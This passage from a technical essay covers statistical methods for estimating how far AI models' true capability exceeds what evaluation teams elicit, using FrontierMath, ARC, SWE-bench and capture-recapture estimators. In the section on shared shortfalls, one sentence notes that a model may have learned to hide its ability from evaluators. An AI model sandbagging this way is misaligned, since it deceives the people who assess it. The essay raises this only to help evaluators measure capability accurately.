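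The researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That is good agreement, although a 2-point error could mean that 4 percent of models exceeded the curve, twice the intended share.

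The main exception was mathematics, where more new models than expected exceeded the curve fitted to the earliest period. A separate analysis estimated the boundary, defined as the 98th percentile of scores, by model size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on a set of hard math problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. The analysis matched models by size but not by training, so better base models may account for part of the rise.

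Taking the early boundary in mathematics as the limit for small models would have been wrong by about 90 points. Zhang and colleagues say that a new type of post-training could raise the boundary at any time, and that the next period's models would then exceed the curve too often. Their check therefore detects a new method only after people have started using it.

The 98th percentile is also not the ceiling of any one model. The curve combines different base models trained with similar amounts of computing power, and 2 percent of the scores are above it by design. Five teams are too few to estimate such a percentile, since the best of five independent teams has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding it.

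### Athletic records

Sports provide far more data than elicitation does. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) collected times that thousands of top sprinters ran between 1991 and 2023, with several fast times per athlete. They estimated a separate limit for each athlete and took the lowest as their estimate of the ultimate record.

| 100 meters | World record | Estimated limit | 95% lower bound |
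|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

In swimming, the estimated limits are further from the world records. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) estimates that the fastest possible time in most events is 93 to 95 percent of the world record time. Race results can't confirm these limits, though a time faster than one of them could refute it.

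Weightlifting is closer to elicitation, because athletes choose what to attempt. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, analyzed 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes, including failed ones. For men weighing 110 kilograms, he estimated that the limits for the two lifts were 1 to 3 percent above the heaviest lifts since 2019. Using only each athlete's best lift of the day raised these estimates by 6 and 12 kilograms, because some of those lifts were lucky.

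Competition results give little information about how far below their own limit athletes set the weight, because the data would look almost the same if all of them left a larger margin. Leonelli therefore had to use outside evidence on how much a person's maximum strength varies from one attempt to the next. An analyst estimating a shortfall shared by all elicitation teams also needs evidence from outside the scores.

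## Tasks solved by some team and tasks solved by none

A total score leaves out which tasks a team solved. Suppose two teams each solve 50 of 100 tasks. They may have solved the same 50, or each may have solved the 50 that the other missed, in which case they have together shown that the model can solve every task. The pooled score, which is the share of tasks solved by at least one team, is 50 percent in the first case, 100 percent in the second, and about 75 percent if the teams' successes are unrelated.

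Even repeated runs of one model can solve different problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original math problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in the web app and six on Epoch's own scaffold. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so they had only four in common.

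### What a pooled score measures

Someone could get the pooled score by running every team's setup on each task, checking the answers, and submitting one that passes. If the budget covers all those runs and the rules allow the check, the ceiling is at least as high as this method's expected score.

Task lists can therefore settle something that totals can't. Teams A to E scored 52, 49, 47, 41 and 30, which fits a ceiling of 55 as well as one of 90. Suppose their task lists give these counts:

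| Number of teams that solved the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 33 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 18 |

The pooled score is 67. If the budget allows all five setups and a checker, a ceiling of 55 is very unlikely, because luck would have to account for the 12-point difference.

If the budget allows only one run or doesn't include a checker, the pooled score can be higher than the ceiling. For example, if five identical teams each run the earlier mixture of tasks once, a third of the tasks are always solved, a third are never solved, and each of the rest has an even chance of being solved. Each team averages 50 percent, but the five together solve about 66 percent, because nearly every even-chance task is solved at least once in five runs.

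A pooled score also means little if answers are easy to guess, as in the probability problems whose right answers took only 30 values. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Cheating can distort a pooled score more than an average, because a task counts in full even if the only team that solved it copied the answer.

Checking can also take a lot of work. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved nine. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so the pooled score was 100 percent. But thirty expert reviewers had to meet for two days to grade the proofs, and the contest subtracted points for wrong answers, so nobody could have scored 100 percent by submitting everything.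 ProofCouncil also cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

### The 2020 ARC contest

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 percent of the 100 private test puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all the entries, 49 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one team. All the teams that contributed to this figure used some form of brute-force program search, in which software tries combinations of simple operations until one turns the example inputs into the example outputs.

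Chollet and colleagues conclude that simple brute-force search could have reached 49 percent in 2020. That estimate is slightly too high, because a combined system would still have had to choose two answers per puzzle. It could have ruled out programs that fail the puzzle's examples, but several programs may fit the examples and give different answers for the new input. By the end of 2024, the best single entry based on brute-force search had reached 40 percent.

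The pooled score wasn't an upper limit either. In 2024 the team MindsAI scored 55.5 percent with test-time training, or training a model further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Researchers had also noticed that program search and direct prediction of the output grid solve quite different puzzles. Entries using only one approach scored about 40 percent at best, and all the top scores came from combining the two.

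The ARC entries were separate programs, not different ways of eliciting one model, so the contest is only an analogy for elicitation. Still, it shows that a best score of 20 percent can be a poor guide to what the existing methods could do together.

### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) pooled ten answers per question from each of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks. They compared the best single model with a perfect router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and with a perfect judge, which selects a correct answer from the full set if there is one.

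| Method | Average over 16 benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | 40.8% |
| Perfect router | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| Perfect judge, one answer per model | 91.7% | 57.4% |
| Perfect judge, ten answers per model | 95.2% | 74.2% |

According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82 percent of model performance. This figure is the average reduction in errors in the last row, calculated for a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, getting ten answers from every model also cost 47 times as much as using the best single model.

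The router's score is hard to estimate because nobody knows each model's true success rate on each question. If we score the router on each question by the highest share of right answers any model got in ten tries, we bring back the winner's curse every time. For example, if all 21 models had a true success rate of 50 percent on a question, the best-scoring one would on average get 79 percent of its ten answers right. Averaging over more answers per model shrinks the error, as it does with repeated runs of a team's setup.

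Fowler's team corrected for this in two ways. First, they computed the naive estimate from different numbers of answers, fit a curve to the results, and took the value the curve approaches as the number of answers grows. Second, they fit a statistical model in which every question has a difficulty and a topic, and every language model has an aptitude for each topic. They then computed the router's score from the fitted success rates instead of the raw ones.

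The curve-fitting correction lowered the average from 89.4 to 88.8 percent. It made a bigger difference on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where it lowered the estimate for the router from 53.6 to 49.1 percent. The best single model scored 35.8 percent, so about a quarter of the router's apparent gain over that model was luck. The correction is uncertain because the researchers had ten answers per question, and in simulations they needed about 50 before the error shrank in a regular way.

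An analyst who picks the best team for each task will make the same error. A pooled score with a permitted checker avoids it, because the checker selects correct answers rather than setups that happened to do well.

### Estimating from the overlap of two teams

The pooled score doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks the model could solve. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, and software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many faults two inspectors both missed. For two elicitation teams,

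estimated number of solvable tasks = solved by team 1 × solved by team 2 ÷ solved by both

If two teams solve 50 tasks each and have 25 in common, the estimate is 100. With 40 in common it is 62.5, and with 50 in common it is 50, so the estimated number of tasks left to find is zero.

The ARC puzzles allow a small check. Two people who tried the private test puzzles solved 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved all 100. Both must have solved 95 of the same puzzles, so the estimate is 97 × 98 ÷ 95, or 100.1. This matches the actual total of 100, but the estimate could hardly have been far off because each person missed so few puzzles.

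The formula assumes that the same tasks are solvable for both teams, and that one team solving a task doesn't change the chance that the other solves it.

### Chao's lower bound

With more than two teams, one can use the tasks that hardly anyone solved. If many tasks have exactly one solver, there are probably others that just missed having one. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a lower bound. Let T be the number of teams and pᵢ the chance that a team solves task i. The expected numbers of tasks with no solver, one solver and two solvers are

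f₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)^T

f₁ = T × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(T−1)

f₂ = ½ × T(T − 1) × Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(T−2)

Each term in the second sum is the square root of the matching terms in the first and third sums multiplied together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is therefore at most the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ (T − 1)/T × f₁² / (2f₂)

In the five-team example, 12 tasks have one solver and 10 have two, so the bound is 4/5 × 144/20, or 5.8. Some team solved 67 of the 100 tasks, so at least about 73 should be solvable.

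The two sides are equal only if all solvable tasks are equally difficult. Otherwise the true number is higher. The bound assumes that the teams are independent and equally skilled. It holds for expected counts, so luck can push the calculated figure above the true number. If only 5 tasks had exactly two solvers, the formula would add 11.5 tasks instead of 5.8.

### Forecasting what more teams would solve

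Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover with a given amount of further searching. The second is much easier to estimate, and the Good–Turing estimate gives this for the next observation. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the estimate with an urn of colored balls. The chance that the next ball has a new color is about the number of colors seen exactly once divided by the number of balls drawn. Strictly, this ratio estimates the chance of a new color just before the last ball was drawn, so it tends to be slightly too high for the next ball.

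Each elicitation team supplies a whole set of solved tasks instead of a single ball, but the reasoning is the same:

expected new tasks from the next team ≈ tasks with exactly one solver ÷ number of teams

In the example, this is 12/5, or 2.4 tasks. It is also the average number of tasks the pool would lose if one of the five teams dropped out. A sixth similar team should therefore add about two tasks to the pooled score, although the best score would rise by only about half a point.

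Good and Toulmin extended the estimate to larger searches. If the further search is t times as large as the first,

expected new items = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, illustrate this with the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught exactly one specimen each of 118 species, two each of 74, three each of 44, and so on. For two more years of trapping, t is 1, and the forecast is 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

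The formula fails when t is well above 1, because the powers of t grow so fast that a few common species dominate the sum. It also works badly with only a handful of teams, even when t = 1. For five more teams, the example gives 12 − 10 + 11 − 16 + 18 = 15 new tasks, more than five times the 2.4 expected from the next team alone. The 18 is the number of tasks that every team solved, and these are not evidence of undiscovered tasks.

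The smoothed version multiplies each term by a weight that is smaller for tasks solved by more teams. The weight for tasks solved by i teams is the chance of at least i successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(1 + t). With t = 1 and k = 3, the weights are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, then zero, and the forecast falls to 10.5 − 5 + 1.4 = 6.9 tasks. Values of k from 2 to 5 give forecasts between 6.5 and 6.9. Five more similar teams would thus raise the pooled score from 67 to about 74.

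Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothed estimates can work for t up to roughly the logarithm of the number of observations, so squaring the number of observations only doubles the range. They also prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin estimate also works for data that arrive in sets, even if the members of a set tend to appear together, as long as the sets are not too large. Prediction is hopeless in his extreme case, where all the animals live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none. A missing tool can have the same effect. If 20 tasks need a web browser and no team had one, none of those tasks appears among the near misses, and no formula here accounts for them.

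### KnowSum: how many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the smoothed estimate to single models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, calling their method KnowSum. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many requests. They did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each.

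| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Comparing elicitation teams only by their total scores discards this information about rarity.

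The researchers tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to forecast how many new theorems the rest contained, and the estimates closely matched the truth. That supports extrapolating to a search up to three times as large as the first. The totals in the table extrapolate to a search 100 times as large, while the natural logarithm of the 600,000 theorem names requested is only about 13.

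As t grows, the smoothed formula approaches a fixed sum, which for k = 8 is 8f₁ − 28f₂ + 56f₃ and so on. The estimates would therefore level off however many theorems the models could prove, so the plateau at about t = 80 doesn't show that they could prove no more.

The totals also depend on the prompt. Clearer instructions and requests for more names at a time raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, whereas a true measure of knowledge wouldn't change with the wording of the request. The estimated total was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for the tiny Llama model, more likely because Claude kept repeating the famous ones than because it knows fewer. KnowSum estimates what a given prompt would eventually produce, which is useful but may be far less than the model could produce with a better prompt.

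### Why unequal difficulty hides solvable tasks

Tasks differ in difficulty, and teams tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose all 100 tasks are solvable, and each team has a 90 percent chance on 50 easy tasks and a 10 percent chance on 50 hard ones. Two independent teams would solve about 50 each and have about 41 in common, mostly easy ones. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or 61, although the true number is 100. In general, if p̄ is the average chance and v is its variance between tasks,

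estimate ≈ true number × p̄² / (p̄² + v)

so any variation in difficulty that the teams share makes the estimate too low.

Specialized teams can cause the opposite error. If the tasks that are easy for one team are hard for the other, both teams solve only about 9 of the same tasks, and the estimate is 278 tasks on a benchmark of 100.

Chao's bound handles shared difficulty better because it uses only the tasks that few teams solved. With five teams in the same example, the expected counts give a total of 97. But that figure depends on about four tasks that exactly two teams solved. If there happened to be only two such tasks, the number the formula adds would double.

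More data won't always solve the problem. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that different reasonable assumptions about how the chance of capture varies between animals can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five rounds of trapping, which could equally be five teams. It compares a model in which the log-odds of catching each animal follow a normal distribution with one in which the chances follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

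| Out of every 100 animals seen | Caught once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal log-odds | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 more |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 more |

Only a very large sample could distinguish the two rows. If five teams have together solved 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, one row implies that 55 are solvable and the other implies 77. In both cases, Chao's bound adds 25 solvable tasks for every 100 already solved. The resulting total is a valid lower bound but is far below both estimates.

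Assuming that no solvable task is extremely hard does not avoid the problem. Link gives a counterexample with six rounds of trapping, in which every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at some point. Two different distributions of capture probability produce exactly the same data, but one implies 22 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other implies 15.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a criterion for when the data determine the total within a chosen family of distributions. Link had accepted that this is possible, but objected that the data can't show which family is right and that an analyst rarely has another reason to prefer one. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, later found that one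 standard type of estimate converges to the highest lower bound that the data can support. For elicitation teams, the task counts alone can justify only a lower bound of this kind, and it covers only tasks that such teams have some chance of solving.

### FrontierMath in October 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools model runs on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. The best single run had solved 29 percent. Across all 127 runs that Epoch had collected, models had solved 165 problems, or 57 percent, at least once.

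| Group of runs | Runs | Share solved | Problems solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

These figures allow a test of the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. GPT-5 solved 134 problems and ChatGPT Agent 142, with 124 in common, so together they solved 152. The estimate is 134 × 142 ÷ 124, or about 153 solvable problems, which would leave one to find. But the other groups had already solved 13 problems that neither of these two did. Largely the same problems were easy for both models, which lowers the estimate, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. The test isn't entirely fair, because the other groups used different models, and Gemini may be able to solve a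 problem that GPT-5 can't.

Chao's bound requires the number of problems solved by exactly two groups, which Epoch AI doesn't report. The groups' totals imply that this number was at most about 50, so the formula adds at least 5 problems to the 165. But the formula assumes equally skilled teams, and these groups range from a single run to 52 runs of many models. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness. It predicts that another group would add 25/6, or about 4 problems, but the existing groups' contributions ranged from 0 to 14.

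ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other group solved, was the only group with a web search tool. Epoch AI considers search the likely explanation, since some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure results that a model could look up. All 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent is a different model from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. But an analyst who had seen only the groups without search would have had a pooled score of 151 and couldn't have told from it that search would help.

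### How Epoch reached a cap of 70 percent

Epoch looked at how the share of problems solved grew with repeated runs, rather than using capture–recapture. Some earlier evidence suggested that this share rises by a constant amount each time the number of runs doubles, which would eventually bring it to 100 percent. For GPT-5, successive doublings added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. If each further doubling added about one point less than the one before, only half a point was left, and Epoch concluded that GPT-5 would probably stay below 50 percent.

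As a check, Epoch picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none of them. This rules out a large number of problems that need only a few dozen more tries, but not a large number of much harder ones. In Epoch's example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would need about 709 tries for an even chance of solving it.

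ChatGPT Agent's gains shrank similarly, from 6.9 points for the first doubling to 4.0 for the fourth, which suggested that it could gain about 6 more. Epoch assumed that no two models would solve the same new problem and added these gains to the pooled score, bringing the total to 64 percent. It then assumed that the remaining models together could gain as much as ChatGPT Agent, which raised the total to 70 percent.

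Epoch calls this guesswork, and the 70 percent is not a confidence limit. Treating the gains as separate raises the cap, which errs on the side of caution. The bigger weakness is that the calculation covers only more runs of the same models with the same tools. The one group with web search added 14 problems, which suggests that a new tool could matter more than many repeat runs.

### What later models solved

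The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Both scores are below the pooled 57 percent of October 2025, so models could in principle have made all of this progress by solving the same problems more reliably. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94 percent by September.

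That doesn't refute the 70 percent cap, which applied to the models of October 2025. Newer models have their own caps, and the benchmark had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced in June that an update had addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In its analysis of the cap, Epoch had assumed an error rate of 10 percent, which it considered cautious. Some of the 125 problems that no model had solved may therefore have been unsolvable as written, or models may have solved them but had their correct answers rejected. Running the October 2025 models on the corrected problems would test the cap properly.

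Tier 4 provides a clearer record of which solved problems were new. By October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT is getting better at mathematics* reports that the other 11 were among the 13 that earlier models had solved by then. If the earlier models are treated as one team and GPT-5.2 Pro as the other, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 13 × 15 ÷ 11, or about 18 solvable problems. After GPT-5.4 was tested, the number ever solved was 20, so the estimate was again too low, although this time a newer model supplied some of the extra solutions.

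GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one new problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a problem that remained unsolved after the tests of GPT-5.2 Pro. That problem's author thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If he is right, the models all fail for the same reason, and a prompt that made them prove each assumption might be enough for them to solve it.

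## When teams share tools, models and ideas

The person who wrote that unsolved FrontierMath problem suspects that every model fails on it for the same reason. Elicitation teams can also all fail for the same reason, and their scores may then agree closely but be far below the ceiling.

### Why scores can't reveal a shared shortfall

Take the earlier equation for a team's score, raise the ceiling by any number k and add k to the shared shortfall:

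score = (ceiling + k) − (shared shortfall + k) − own shortfall + noise

The two k's cancel, so every score stays the same, whatever the noise was. So does anything an analyst computes from the scores, such as the top gap, the variance or a fitted endpoint. In the example with ceilings of 55 and 90, k = 35.

The scores limit the shared shortfall to at most 48 points if A's 52 contains no luck, since no ceiling is above 100. Within that limit, they give no evidence for one value over another. Someone who thought before the test that a shared shortfall of 35 points was as likely as none, wherever the top of the teams' range turned out to be, should still think so afterwards.

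For the same reason, scores alone cannot give a useful confidence limit for the ceiling. Suppose a formula calculates a number from the scores that is at or above the ceiling 95 percent of the time, whatever the ceiling and the shared shortfall are. If we raise the ceiling to 100 and raise the shared shortfall to match, the distribution of scores stays the same. The formula must therefore return 100 or more at least 95 percent of the time, even when the true ceiling is 55. The 80 percent limit of 64 for the five teams avoids this problem because it covers only what similar teams could reach.

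Adding more teams of the same kind or lengthening the benchmark would not help, because the cancellation works for any number of scores. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar cancellation in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which studies how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank models. A scaffold that shifts every model's score equally drops out of their formula for models, because it doesn't change the order. They measure reliability as the squared correlation between measured and true standing. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the figures for models by at most about 0.10. A benchmark can therefore rank the teams' systems almost perfectly and still provide little information about the model.

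Task lists help a little. If the budget covers all five setups and a checker, the five teams' pooled score puts the ceiling at 67 or more, allowing for some luck. If no single team of this kind could expect more than 55, the teams share a shortfall of at least 12 points, because none of them combined the methods. But the lists don't show whether the ceiling is 67 or 90, because they would look the same if the model could solve 23 more tasks that no team's setup had any chance of solving.

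### Where shared shortfalls come from

Teams often use the same scaffold. Of the 166 public SWE-bench Verified runs analyzed in *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), 39 used mini-swe-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of that benchmark with mini-swe-agent, 63.2 percent with a fuller scaffold and 63.7 percent with its developer's own scaffold. Several teams using mini-swe-agent could therefore have reported similar scores that were all about 10 points below what the model could achieve. Retry limits and other settings sometimes differed, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was only 2 points.

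Other results seem to suggest that scaffolds hardly matter. Bulut treats the log-odds of solving a task as a run's ability minus the task's difficulty, where ability is the sum of effects from the language model, the scaffold and the particular pair. Bulut could separate these effects best in 35 runs, where each model appeared in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. In those runs, the language model accounted for 81 percent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14 percent and the pair for 5 percent, although the interval for the scaffold runs from 2 to 39 percent. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variance in whether a run solved a task, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task.

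These percentages measure differences between scaffolds that people used. A component missing from every scaffold would add nothing to the variance, however much it might have raised the scores. Scores in Dan's comparison were also between 84 and 98 percent, which left little room for improvement.

Teams also copy published prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which software improved a simple coding scaffold and researchers then measured what each part contributed. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and better tools added 3.3, but the new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. If every team had used that prompt, all their scores would have fallen by about the same amount. Teams that varied only their prompts would all have missed the gain from memory.

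A limit on tokens or time makes every team fall short of the ceiling if the ceiling is defined for a larger budget than the teams had. Dan and colleagues stopped every run after 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 of 642 runs, but 65 of these passed anyway, so running out of time explains at most 13 failures, or 2 percentage points. The shortfall can be larger, since teams that all stopped at 5 million tokens would have missed the 8 percent of AISI's tasks that took at least 10 million.

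Shared limits on access have the same effect. Outside teams often can't retrain a model, so if the ceiling is defined as what someone with the developer's access could achieve, they all miss whatever retraining would add. Retraining can add a lot. In the 2024 ARC contest, MindsAI used test-time training to score well above the best brute-force entry.

All the teams may also lack the same tool, as most groups of FrontierMath runs lacked web search. This is a shared shortfall only if the definition of the ceiling allows the tool. Dan and colleagues disabled web tools for every system to prevent cheating. If the definition also forbids web access, their ban lowers the ceiling itself.

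Finally, the model may underperform for every team because it refuses some tasks, gives up early or, as in some experiments, has learned to hide its ability. Its scores on other benchmarks provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variance in scores across models and benchmarks. If every team's score is far below what the model's other results predict, every team may be missing some of its ability, or the model may just be weak in that area. The same analysis found a second component, only borderline significant, that mainly distinguished Claude models, which did relatively well on agentic tasks and worse on vision and mathematics.

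Flawed tasks can be mistaken for a shortfall that all teams share. Dan and colleagues rewrote the instructions of 27 tasks, 18 of which every earlier configuration had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. On SWE-bench Verified, all 166 of Bulut's runs failed the same 27 of the 500 tasks. The results alone can't show which of these tasks are flawed, which are beyond the models and which need something that every scaffold lacked.

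### Eight methods with nearly the same score

*ReCreate* (2026) shows how misleading agreement between methods can be. It tested the small model gpt-5-mini with eight existing methods, including standard prompting techniques and systems that design their own scaffolds. Their average scores over 13 benchmarks ranged from 55.60 to 60.62, and the top two were only 0.05 points apart. Robson and Whitlock's formula adds 19 times that gap to the best score, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of 61.6.

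The researchers' own method scored 66.15. It had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, read detailed records of gpt-5-mini's attempts at about 20 practice tasks in each area and rewrite the scaffold. The researchers credit these records for the improvement, since many automatic methods learn only from scores. The stronger model also mattered, since when gpt-5-mini rewrote its own scaffold, the result failed to beat human-designed scaffolds in most areas.

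The new method's developers ran all nine methods in the comparison and may have put less work into tuning the other eight. Some of Claude's knowledge may also have entered the scaffold, so a strict definition of permitted methods could exclude the scaffold. But if the definition allows it, the eight older methods were all at least 5.5 points below the ceiling, and the tiny gap between the best two did not indicate this shortfall.

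### How many independent teams the scores are worth

Sharing tools also makes scores rise and fall together. A simple model of this gives every pair of teams the same correlation ρ:

score of team i = μ + σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and Z and all the Eᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z is the same for every team and might represent how well a public scaffold suits this benchmark. Each Eᵢ is specific to one team.

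The best team is the one with the highest Eᵢ, because Z moves all the scores equally. Z is zero on average, so

expected best of n teams = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the expected best of n independent standard normal draws, or 1.42 for eight teams. With ρ = 0.5, the best of eight is on average 1.42 × √0.5 = 1.01 standard deviations above the mean. Four independent teams would reach 1.03 and three would reach 0.85, so by interpolation the eight are worth about 3.9 independent teams.

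The average of the scores gives a different number. Its variance is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of N independent teams would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

effective number for the average = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For eight teams:

| Correlation ρ | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Independent teams with the same expected best | Independent teams with an equally precise average |
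|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The two effective numbers differ because Z affects the best score and the average in different ways. Adding teams averages out the Eᵢ but not Z, so with ρ = 0.5 the average over any number of teams is no more precise than the average over two independent teams. The expected best keeps rising as teams join, because each new team brings another chance of a high Eᵢ, but it rises more slowly than it would with independent teams. With ρ = 0.5, it takes about 28 teams to match the expected best of eight independent ones.

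When only some teams share a scaffold, the effective number of independent teams again differs between the best score and the average. Suppose teams A, B and C always get identical scores, while D and E are independent. The best of the five scores is then the best of three independent draws, so the five teams are equivalent to three independent teams. For the average, they are equivalent to only 2.3, because the shared scaffold's score counts three times.

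Neither number includes the shared shortfall, which has already lowered μ. Z raises scores as often as it lowers them, but the shared shortfall can only lower them. Adding the same constant to every team's shortfall doesn't change any correlation. If eight teams work independently but all lack a web browser, their effective number is 8, and they all miss the tasks that need a browser. The effective number could be close to 1, with almost no shared shortfall, if all eight had copied one nearly perfect setup.

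### Measuring how much teams overlap

We can't estimate ρ from the total scores of one contest, because all the teams share a single value of Z. The observed spread reflects only σ × √(1 − ρ). A standard deviation of 5 points could come from independent teams with σ = 5, or from teams with ρ = 0.8 and σ = 11.2. In both cases, the best of eight teams scores on average 7.1 points above the mean of the eight. An analyst who starts from the observed spread has already allowed for the correlation, so applying the factor √(1 − ρ) again would count it twice.

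Task-by-task results contain more information. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of tasks on which two systems both succeed or both fail. If their success rates are a₁ and a₂, unrelated successes would give

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

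A score of 0 means that two systems agree no more often than their success rates predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The score corrects for success rates because two unrelated systems that each solve 90 percent of tasks would agree on 82 percent of them by chance.

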